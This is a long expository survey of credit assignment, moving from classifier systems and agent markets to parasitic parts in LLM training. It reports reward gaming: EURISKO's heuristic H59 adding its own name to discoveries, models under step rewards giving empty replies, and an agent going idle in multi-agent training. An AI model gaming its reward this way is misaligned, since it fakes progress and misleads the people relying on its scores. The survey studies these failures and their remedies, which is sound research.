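Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla lowered the learning rate to 0.002, which made the error estimates more realistic. But XCS did no better on the rare class, because the overgeneral rules were also reproducing much more often. At the same imbalance, the action set for one address and answer in the rare class forms about once in 2,064 steps. An overgeneral rule can reproduce about every 25 steps, or about 80 times as often. Deletion applies to the whole population, so even a perfect rule for a rare case may disappear before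 it has reproduced.

They then lowered the learning rate and made breeding less frequent in proportion to the imbalance, which let XCS solve the task with up to 256 common cases per rare case. They suspected that it fell short of 2,000 because the starting population contained too few rules for the rare class. *Evolutionary rule-based systems for imbalanced data sets* (2008) reports that the population needs to grow only in proportion to the imbalance to supply enough of these rules.

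In real data, nobody knows in advance how rare each situation is, and a data set with equal classes can still contain rare situations. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla therefore used the overgeneral rules to measure the imbalance. A rule that has matched 500 cases of one class and five of another suggests a ratio of 100 to one in the area it covers. The program then uses this ratio to adjust the learning rate and the frequency of breeding. This version also solved the multiplexer at 256 to one, though it took a little longer.

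It is less clear how well this works outside the multiplexer. On 25 real two-class data sets, XCS did significantly better than a rival method in 12 pairwise comparisons and significantly worse in eight. A simple nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each new case by the most similar old ones, did better in 16 and worse in seven. The data sets had at most about 23 common cases per rare case, so they did not test extreme imbalance. On the most imbalanced one, XCS scored 20 out of 100 and the decision-tree program C4.5 80, but on the next most imbalanced, XCS scored 59 and C4.5 34.

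### Conditions for reliable learning

The theory of XCS explains when to expect success, and many of these failures occur where its assumptions don't hold. For example, the calculation of the pressure towards general rules assumes that every input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is often untrue in mazes and imbalanced data.

*Toward a Theory of Generalization and Learning in XCS* (2004), by Butz and colleagues, identifies several challenges and argues that XCS learns reliably when it meets them. Otherwise, XCS may still succeed if small improvements in a rule also raise its fitness. This happens to a small extent in the multiplexer problem, but not at all in a parity task, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. There, a rule that specifies all but one of the bits is still right only half the time, so accuracy-based fitness cannot distinguish it from a rule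 made entirely of wildcards.

XCS's settings also affect how soon it can distinguish accurate rules from inaccurate ones. In *Theoretical XCS parameter settings of learning accurate classifiers*, Nakata, Browne and colleagues (2017) used mathematics to derive settings for the learning rate, the accuracy test and the point at which one rule may absorb another. Nakata and Browne extended the theory in 2020. In *XCS Theory*, a page accompanying the code, Nakata reports that the new settings let XCS easily solve several problems on which it had struggled.

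Whatever its settings, XCS cannot detect an exception that has not yet occurred. A rule that is wrong once in 200 cases has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in its first 200 uses, and it needs about 600 uses for a 95% chance of making at least one. Any guarantee that XCS will identify such a rule as inaccurate therefore depends on how often the exceptions appear.

Kerstin Eder and colleagues (2011), at the University of Bristol, applied XCS to checking the designs of digital circuits. They found it inadequate for problems in which the best rules overlap heavily, especially when the aim was a good set of rules and not just correct answers. They concluded that their experiments refuted the claim that XCS can learn any true-or-false function given enough resources.

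*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) says that classifier systems often produce overgeneral rules and lack an explicit way to remove them. It uses fuzzy conditions, which can match an input partially. For example, a rule for temperatures between 20 and 30 degrees might apply fully at 25 but only weakly at 29. An overly broad rule therefore has less influence near its edges, where it is most likely to be wrong, so it does less harm even if the system doesn't identify it as overgeneral.

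*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) is about which functions a classifier system can represent. It builds on XCSF, a version of XCS in which each rule uses a linear formula to predict a number for one region of the inputs. Proving that some set of rules can represent a function does not prove that breeding and deletion will find or keep those rules. XCSF still bases fitness on accuracy, so rare exceptions can remain hidden. If a rule fits its region perfectly except for a spike 1000 units high covering 1/200 of it, the rule's average error is only about 10.

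## Markets of agents with ownership and conserved money

XCS does away with Holland's market, but Eric Baum thought the market was worth keeping and that its rules of trade were at fault. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, which trains a population of agents. Each agent is a small program with its own money. It does the job of a rule but can carry out many actions in a row.

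### Where credit leaks

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argued that no rule in Holland's design clearly owns a reward, because many rules are active at once and those active when the reward arrives usually share it. They compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding an animal but everyone bears the damage.

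Suppose five useful rules share a reward of 50, so each receives 10. If a sixth rule becomes active at the same time and its action lowers the reward to 40, each of the six receives about 6.7. The sixth rule profits if it bid less than that, even though its action reduced the total reward by 10.

Money also leaks into many classifier systems when a new rule starts with strength that no other rule gave up. Suppose the rule starts with 100, bids a tenth of its strength each time it fires and never earns anything. It pays 10, then 9, then 8.1, and after seven firings it has given more than half of its starting strength to its suppliers. If breeding keeps producing such rules, their suppliers have a steady income even when no reward ever arrives.

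Jürgen Schmidhuber had tried to close this second leak in 1987 with a family of systems called PSALMs. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes them as the first systems required to conserve total credit. Only outside reward could increase the total, and only consumption could reduce it. The agents could also build, connect and modify other agents and transfer credit to them, so the system was supposed to learn how to assign credit as well as how to act. In 1989 Schmidhuber applied conservation to a neural network in the "neural bucket brigade", in which connection strengths serve as money.

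Kwee and colleagues think that PSALM3, one of these systems, still lacked a protection that Hayek has. Conservation kept agents from creating money, but an agent could still take money from another and use it for a while without helping the system.

Baum therefore added ownership. Everything in the system belongs to some agent, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. These principles draw partly on *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which proposed building software from objects that could transfer their rights only by mutual consent.

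### One owner at a time

Hayek treats the whole world as a single item for sale. Whichever agent owns it is the only one that may act on it, sell it or collect reward from it. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the world and produces a number, which serves as its estimate of the value of the state it would reach. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less.
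2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous owner. The first winner in each problem has no previous owner to pay, so its payment leaves the system.
3. The winner carries out its actions and keeps any reward.
4. The program holds another auction, and the owner receives the next winning bid.

The owner can bid too. If it wants to keep the world, it can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

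Agents also pay a tax of one millionth of a unit for every instruction they execute. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy the standard starting capital from its own money. In return, it receives about a tenth of the copy's profits. The program removes an agent when its money falls below its starting capital and returns the remaining money to its creator.

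Since the payments between agents cancel out, their combined profit on a problem is

total profit = reward − first bid − taxes

Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a marked car out. The profits below are calculated from those bids, before deducting taxes and payments to creators.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
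|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853, from itself | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13, the reward | −0.853 |

The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the first bid. A1198 slightly overestimated the last two positions and lost money here, but it made profits on other problems.

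Hayek keeps an agent's bid separate from its wealth, which makes losses more dangerous than under Holland's scheme, where a parasite lost less as it weakened. An agent in Hayek that pays 50 and gets 50 back 60% of the time loses 20 per purchase on average, and its bids don't shrink as long as it can afford the price. If earlier profits had left it 400 above its starting capital, it would last about 20 more purchases. A parasite in Hayek also can't fire alongside a useful agent and share its pay, because only one agent acts at a time.

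### A do-nothing agent in the market

An agent might still buy the world, do nothing and sell it on. Such an agent could, for example, enter the Rush Hour auction that A1006 won with a bid of 9.208.

If the do-nothing agent bids 9.1, it loses the auction. If it bids 9.3, it wins and pays A1011, but the position hasn't changed, so its program produces 9.3 again. It keeps buying the world from itself until the problem reaches its limit, about 23 auctions in this case. No reward arrives, so the agent has lost 9.3 and other agents have lost the chance to act after it.

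A more durable idler makes an irrelevant change, such as moving a car that blocks nothing. Because the position is now different, the idler's bid may drop and A1006 may buy. If A1006 bids 9.208 for either position, the idler has to pay at least 9.208 to win and gets 9.208 back, so it breaks even at best.

Only the tax then removes an idler. If its program has 100 instructions and runs in 20 auctions per problem, it pays 0.002 in tax per problem. A newcomer with only its starting capital falls below the limit at once, but an idler that had once made a profit of 1 could survive for about 500 problems. There is little room to raise the tax, because the whole economy collapsed into essentially random agents when Baum and Durdanovic let money drain out too fast. They had to keep the tax below a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction.

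An idler can make a real profit if a later agent overvalues what the idler sells. Suppose an agent always bids 5 for two positions, one of which leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing. If the two are equally common, the buyer breaks even on average, and whoever delivers the worthless position receives 5, much as Westerdale's freeloader did. Every trade is voluntary and money is conserved, so neither of Baum's principles forbids this. The profit can end if the system discovers a competitor that recognises the good position and bids 6 for it. The careless buyer then gets only the worthless position, loses 5 each time and goes broke.

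### What Baum proved and what he conjectured

In the abstract of his *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998; abstract reprinted by a discussion group, the Emergent Epistemology Salon, 2007), Baum offers a result analogous to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. Under that theorem's conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Baum's result covers agents that may have limited computing power but are rational, meaning they accept only profitable trades. He only conjectures that agents that start with little knowledge, and so are not rational, can evolve into a working economy.

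The idea behind the rational case comes from the formula for total profit. If a new agent makes money and no other agent loses any, the world must be paying the agents more in total.

The claim that a newcomer can profit only by increasing what the world pays is strictly true only when bids are already close to full value. Suppose an agent buys a state for 5 and earns 10 from it. A copy that bids 6 takes its place and makes 4, though the world pays no more than before. This does no harm, since the copy does the same useful work, but profit doesn't prove a new contribution while bids are still well below full value.

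### Copying a stack of blocks

The main test was Blocks World. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks, and the system has to copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time among the other three. If it declares that it is done and the copy is right, it receives a reward equal to the height of the stack, and otherwise it gets nothing. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the height, and only one of them earns the reward.

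Baum and Durdanovic trained the third version, Hayek3, on larger problems as it improved. In some runs they gave it an instruction that counts the blocks already correct.

| System | Help supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek3 | Count of correct blocks | 100 blocks almost always, and 200 blocks almost 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek3 | None | About 50 blocks |
| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | Count, and told when the stack is finished | 8 blocks |
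| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | Told when the stack is finished | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming in Hayek3's language | Told when the stack is finished | At best, 80% of 4-block and 30% of 5-block problems |
| Hayek3 with a lottery to pick the winner | Count of correct blocks | Never more than 6 blocks |

Genetic programming breeds whole programs, and since it used the same programming language, the language alone can't explain Hayek3's success.

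With the count supplied, the trained system had about a thousand agents of three kinds. Some cleared wrong blocks off the copy, most shuffled blocks around and added a few correct ones, and others declared the problem finished. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks. On the largest problems, hundreds of agents acted in sequence, with a reward only at the end. Classifier systems had rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

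Hayek3 also solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles across its runs, and nine at once in its best run. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles. On Rubik's cube, Hayek3 stopped improving after a few days. In one set of runs, it got about ten of the small cubes in place. Baum and Durdanovic thought the next useful piece of program was by then too long for evolution to find.

Some experiments deliberately broke the rules of the economy. When new agents received money from outside, or a bug let agents create it, the system quickly learned to exploit the free money and stopped solving problems. This is fairly direct support for conserving money.

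The lottery is harder to interpret. Baum and Durdanovic treat it as a breach of property rights, since the highest bidder may not get the world and an owner can't be sure of keeping it. But a lottery among a thousand agents also produces very poor decisions. If one agent bids twice as much as each of the other 999, it wins about once in 500 auctions. A system that needs hundreds of good moves in a row would then fail even with perfect credit assignment.

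Conserving money also rules out some useful arrangements. An agent goes broke unless, on average, the next owner's payment plus any reward at least equals what the agent paid. A programmer would often give an agent a high bid just to make it act first, for example when an exception has to override a default. But if a lower bidder acts next and no reward arrives in between, the exception loses money however useful it is. Because of this, the first version of Hayek could solve large Blocks World problems only if it received extra rewards for partial progress.

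### Rebuilding Hayek

In *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) moved to a more powerful language in which each agent matches a pattern in a description of the world. They reported that this version, Hayek4, learned a set of agents that could copy stacks of any height.

Kwee and colleagues found Hayek4 difficult to reproduce. They simplified it to one rule per agent and a fixed reward of 100, and adjusted each agent's bid by temporal-difference learning. When they put in the five agents of the universal solution by hand, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When they let agents have offspring, progress became much slower, probably because the new agents always outbid the agents that already worked. Without the hand-made agents to start from, the system usually got stuck at about five blocks.

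They then gave it one bit of memory and tried it in Woods101, the maze with two places that look alike. It had found a working solution after about 1,000 problems. The population grew to 1,000 agents or more, but only eight remained at the end, all bidding 100.

One of its routes contains a sequence very close to a do-nothing trade. When the animat starts on the left with the memory bit at 0, one agent sets the bit to 1, the next moves north, and a third sets the bit back to 0. The animat then reaches the food in three more moves. With an agent that moved north regardless of the bit's value, neither change would have been needed, and the route would have taken four auctions instead of six.

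The market put little pressure on agents to find the shorter route, because each agent in the chain buys and sells for 100 and no discount makes a longer chain less valuable. The first memory change is useful when the animat starts on the right, so the agent that makes it is useful overall. But even a useless agent could have stayed, since Hayek4 removes agents that have been inactive for about 100 problems, and an agent that keeps trading is never inactive.

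### Second-price auctions and clones

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) noted in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that, as far as they knew, nobody had proved that any of these bidding schemes would make a whole system behave optimally. They changed the auction and proved something close to that.

In Hayek, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid less than the state is worth to it. Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a state is worth 10 to an agent and its rival bids 8, the agent pays 8 whether it bids 9 or 100. Its best policy is to bid exactly what the state is worth to it, whatever the other agents bid.

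Each of their agents has one fixed action and learns only how much to bid. The winner's profit is

profit = reward + γ × highest bid on the next step − second-highest bid now

where γ is the discount. Their theorem is about the case in which every agent bids its true value, meaning the total discounted reward to expect if it acts now and the system acts optimally from then on. The highest bidder is then always the best choice. They proved that these bids are a Nash equilibrium, a state of affairs in which no agent can gain by changing its bids alone. If the task has a fixed maximum length, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

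The accounting is flawed because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, so the difference is new money. An agent with no close competitor can bid far too much at no cost to itself and make earlier states look more valuable than they are. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

They fix it by giving every agent at least one clone with the same action. At the equilibrium, a clone values each state exactly as the original does, so the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays what the seller receives. In Holland's market, by contrast, duplicates only diluted income.

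The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning agents will reach it, and bad equilibria exist too. Suppose a state is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither has a reason to change, and the worse agent stays in control.

Chang and colleagues trained neural networks to do the bidding and tested the idea on a row of six states. The system earned a reward of 0.8 if it reached the rightmost state within 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving left from the middle of the row is worth only about 2% less than moving right, so small errors in the bids matter. Without clones, none of three payment schemes found the best policy. Where payments created money, agents for moving left even outbid agents for moving right. The version that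 learned fastest had clones and passed on only the second-highest bid, so that credit balanced even when the clones' bids differed.

In a second task, an agent profits by selling to itself. In state 1, one agent can earn 0.3 by staying there. Another can earn 0.5 by moving to state 0, and the move back earns another 0.5. Going back and forth is the better policy because it earns 0.5 per step.

Suppose there are no clones and a seller receives only the second-highest bid. Only one agent has a worthwhile move in state 0, so the second-highest bid there is 0. The agent that moves from state 1 to state 0 therefore values its turn at 0.5. The agent that stays in state 1 can sell the state back to itself at its rival's bid of 0.5. Ignoring the discount, it values its turn at 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so it wins every time and the system never leaves state 1. Adding a clone of the agent that returns from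 state 0 makes the two highest bids there equal, and in the experiment the system with clones earned more.

Competition between clones also removes all the profit. At this market's equilibrium, the winner pays exactly what its turn is worth and breaks even, so a useful agent earns no more than a do-nothing agent that resells at cost. Discounting still keeps the do-nothing agent from winning. In a state worth 0.8, doing nothing for one step is worth 0.792, so a do-nothing agent that bids its true value loses to the agent with the best move.

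The cloned system also did well on larger tasks. In a simulated building with two rooms, its agents were ready-made skills, such as opening the door or reaching a coloured goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from one goal to another, the market adapted significantly faster than a single network choosing among the same skills, though this result was averaged over only three runs. In another test, the agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until a separate program could read them, and the average score was 0.933 out of 1. The set of actions was fixed throughout, so these results don't show whether such a market could discover good agents, which Kwee and colleagues had found difficult.

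Similar markets now appear outside reinforcement learning. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) lists two as related work. One is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns a probability to a mathematical sentence according to its price in a prediction market, where a bet on the sentence pays off roughly when someone proves it. The other is the boundedly rational inductive agent, which hands each decision to the trader that bids most for it. The paper also mentions a suggestive analogy between markets and backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, but only for markets like Hayek's, in which one agent acts at a time.

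## Do later learning systems reward free-riding parts?

Parasitic and overgeneral rules depended on three features of the systems they appeared in. The program kept and bred rules individually, it chose them by a number stored with each rule, and a rule could raise its number without raising the whole system's reward. Other learning systems with these features could have the same problem, whether their parts are rules, saved memories or steps in an argument.

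The parasite in the invented memory task was a string of eight symbols that happened to collect payments. The genetic algorithm copied strings that collected payments, so a rule could be copied without intending anything.

Removing one of the features changes the problem. LS-1 did not score rules individually, so a useless rule had no score to raise. Baum's market made it harder for an idle agent to profit.

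### EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic

A part can also raise its score by altering the record of who deserves credit. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that looked for new concepts and new rules of thumb, called heuristics, in fields ranging from circuit design to a naval war game. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1000, which reflected how useful it had been. The program also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the science writer George Johnson, this entry at first always held Lenat's name, but more and more entries came to name a heuristic instead.

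One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared.

Holland's parasites and EURISKO's faulty heuristics need different remedies. EURISKO's heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard, and Lenat eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. That would not have stopped Holland's parasites, which gained strength under the bucket brigade's own formulas without editing the records.

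### Saved memories with scores

Some recent agents built on large language models learn without changing the model. The program saves records of past attempts or pieces of advice, gives each a usefulness score, and shows the model the most promising ones when a similar task comes up. This is close to Holland's design because each entry has its own score, which affects whether the program keeps using it.

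*AdMem* (2026) describes a memory of this kind and notes a weakness in it. The program updates the score of every entry it retrieved for an action, even if the model ignored the entry. If it always retrieves two entries together, and the model follows one and ignores the other, both scores rise when the action succeeds. This is Holland's "more interesting case", in which a parasite fires alongside the rule responsible for the success. The program deletes entries that are repeatedly retrieved before failures, but it keeps an ignored entry as long as the entry retrieved with it leads to success.

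One response is to check whether the agent used the entry. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a judge searches the agent's record for an action that reflects the entry's content. If a note recommends a delay between retries, planning to add the delay counts as acting on the note, but only printing the code does not. The judge also records harm, such as a false lead, because an entry can influence the agent without helping it.

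Scores can also be wrong from the start. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with no correct answers to check against, so the model or a closely related one grades each episode before the program stores it. The program then retrieves and reinforces the episodes that the grading model overrated most.

Selecting the highest-scoring memory makes the error worse. Suppose ten memories each have a true usefulness of 0.5, and the grader's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.65, although that memory is no more useful than the rest. If the model imitates it and the same grader approves the result, the next episode starts out overrated too. The paper recommends correcting scores with a second signal whose errors are uncorrelated with those of the first.

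Even accurate scores for individual entries would not show which collection works best. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of agents that use stored skills, reports a case in which expanding sets of helpful skills to a library of 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. The review describes this as a single conditional case study. The drop also doesn't show that any skill was free-riding, since a large library may make the right skill harder to find.

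### Reasoning steps that score well

Language models often solve problems in written steps, and training can reward each step separately. A second model, called a process reward model, scores the steps, and training makes high-scoring kinds of step more likely. Once the answer is finished, the steps are gone and only the model's tendency to write certain kinds of step remains, so nothing corresponds exactly to a stored rule in a classifier system.

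Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied what happens when each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, the usual method in reinforcement learning. Their scoring model had learned from solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They give the example of a faulty nine-step response in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

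| Step | Purpose | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by the minimum method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
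| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under summing, the planning steps gain credit even though the solution went wrong, and every solving step loses credit, including the two that scored well. If the model had stopped after step 3, the total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. Training therefore pushes the model towards planning without solving, as Cheng and colleagues observed.

Their alternative scores a response by its worst step. The pure form credits every step up to the worst one with that step's score and gives later steps nothing. The table uses a softer version, which gives low scores more weight. It lowers the credit of all nine steps, most at step 5, where the first error occurs.

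Cheng and colleagues compared the methods by training a mathematical model with seven billion adjustable numbers on about 8,000 problems.

| Training signal | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 after 80 updates |
| Step scores, minimum method | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum method, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

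Summing made the model worse than it had been before training. Its performance collapsed at update 25, and checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum method, the same checks raised the average by four points, but nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. The average of the other four benchmarks rose by less than one point.

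The minimum method also failed eventually when it used only step scores. At update 270, the step-based reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in all their experiments of this kind. The model had begun to give empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the scoring model, which processes text from left to right and so can't take into account that nothing follows the step it is scoring.

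Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step does not discourage a model from stopping early, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. A full solution therefore cannot score higher than its opening steps alone, and only a check on the final answer rewards the model for continuing.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learned to edit video with software tools. After update 30, the model's step reward kept rising while its reward for the finished task fell. It kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the step reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, which suggests that step rewards can be useful early in training and harmful later.

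*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques like those people write. When the reward depended on how many of the points in the human critiques it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under a stricter measure, it eventually repeated the same critique over and over, and again the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

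Summing step scores rewards repetition, since ten copies of a step that scores 0.8 total 8. *rePIRL* (2026) instead averages the scores when it trains its scoring model, so ten copies still score 0.8. This removes the gain from repetition, but a step that looks good and contributes nothing can still score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this kind of exploitation as a general weakness of step-level rewards.

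### Teams in which one agent stops contributing

Free-riding can also appear when the parts have no separate scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same language model with different instructions. Training gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

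Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's turns and recording how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. That agent often left its turns blank or merely summarised what the other agent had written.

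On MATH500, the trained team scored 74.4%, down from 75.0% before training, a difference of only three problems out of 500. Training raised the average across seven benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.0, so the team improved while one of its agents was ceasing to contribute. A single model trained alone averaged 55.1, which is stronger evidence than the MATH500 drop that the team was wasting its second agent.

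Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in four turns and the other in eight, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so the formula strengthened laziness whenever those conversations succeeded.

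The formula penalises each turn of a failed conversation more when the conversation is short, because dividing by four instead of eight doubles the penalty as well as the credit. This contradicts their claim that short conversations also have an advantage when they fail because the formula penalises them less. The division may still favour laziness on balance, but their argument for this holds only for conversations that succeed.

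Their experiments with the remedy provide more direct evidence. The remedy drops the division, gives extra credit to influential turns, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The averages below cover the four benchmarks on which they tested it with each component removed.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents, original method | 41.0 |
| One model alone | 46.2 |
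| Two agents, new method | 50.0 |
| New method, but keeping the division | 45.0 |
| New method without credit for influence | 43.6 |
| New method without restarts | 47.2 |

All three components helped, though one benchmark is so small that a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points. Influence is an internal score, and a misleading turn can influence the next one as much as a helpful turn does. The new method combines influence with the reward for a correct answer, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

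A lazy agent is more like a useless member of Smith's classifier corporations than one of his parasites. The parasites gained individual scores they had not earned, but the reasoning agent had no individual score, so being idle did not change its share of the credit.

### Paying for what would be lost

A more direct test of a part's contribution is to remove it and see how much worse the system does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a pair of language-model agents by comparing each joint result with the result when one agent is absent. The training often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied across models and data sets.

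The bucket brigade gives the same credit to the stage-setting rule and to a parasite that always fires with it. Removing each rule in turn would have distinguished them, because the consumer would still have received its reward without the parasite but would have received nothing without the stage-setting rule.

The test is less fair to parts that can replace each other. If either of two agents can solve a problem alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Each of the two agents then gets half the credit, and a third that never contributes gets none. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit alongside a reward shared by all agents.

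The calculation takes much longer as the number of parts grows. Four agents can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and each extra agent doubles the number. For a classifier system with 400 rules, even removing one rule at a time would mean running every test another 400 times.

Giving agents individual credit doesn't always produce a better team. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small language models to answer ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on their agreeing on the correct answer, estimating each agent's contribution gave a final team reward of 0.910, against 0.838 for a method without this estimate. Under another reward setting, the method without the estimate had the higher average, although the error bars overlapped. With only ten questions, the experiment is weak evidence about larger tasks. Many current methods still give every agent the shared reward, and *Reinforcement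 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

### Training a whole network on one loss

The analogy with classifier systems is weaker for an ordinary neural network trained end to end. Such a network has a single loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Gradient descent adjusts all the connections together, each according to how a small change in it would affect that loss. No connection receives its own reward, and training does not involve selecting connections to copy.

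If part of a network produces a signal that has no effect on the output, a small change to that part leaves the loss unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero, and training neither strengthens nor weakens it. The part may remain in the network, but it doesn't grow stronger and leave more copies, as a parasite rule did.

Gradient descent does not guarantee that the loss measures the right thing. Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also used gradients to update their language models, but the trouble came from how they or their predecessors had turned results into credit for each step or turn. Parts can also be scored separately again when a system contains several networks, as in the auctions among learned agents, where each bidder learns from its own profit.

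### Demski's comparison and the replies to it

Abram Demski connects classifier systems to modern machine learning in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. In his view, the backpropagation used to train neural networks correctly passes credit back along chains, as the bucket brigade was meant to do.

The bucket brigade resembles backpropagation more in its goal than in its mechanism. Backpropagation passes information back through a calculation whose operations are all known, while the bucket brigade had to pass credit back through time, across events in a world the system did not know in advance. In this respect it is more like temporal-difference learning, and Demski accordingly names Q-learning as a second advance the field needed.

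Demski's main concern is a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. If a program predicts rain and the day is sunny, the error shows which way to correct the prediction. But when a program takes an action, it gets only the result of that action, which doesn't show whether another would have done better. He calls this the "gradient gap", and suggests that a learner can close it only by first learning to predict how well things will go, then using those predictions to judge its actions.

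The predicting part then needs protection from the acting part, which might otherwise change the predictions to make its own choices look good. Demski cites the bucket brigade's parasites as a warning of how easily credit can be misassigned. Lenat's protected code in EURISKO served a similar purpose. Demski calls this half of the essay intuitive and conjectural.

One commenter objected that REINFORCE, a standard learning method, has no part that makes predictions. It makes all the actions that preceded a reward more likely, in proportion to the reward. Demski first answered that the method depends on dividing experience into episodes. The commenter proposed a version without episodes, in which older actions receive less credit. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample, since undeserved rewards and punishments should cancel out over time, though he thought this version might still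 require similar situations to recur.

Other commenters suggested Shapley values. Demski replied that these require knowing what would have happened without each contributor, and that a system that learns as it acts cannot go back and try again. The language-model teams avoid this difficulty because they can repeat the same problem during training as often as necessary.

In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that removal can measure the wrong thing. A person who lost all their blood would die, but that does not mean they would benefit from more of it. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a slightly larger contribution from each part would improve the result, and noted that this leads back to gradient descent.
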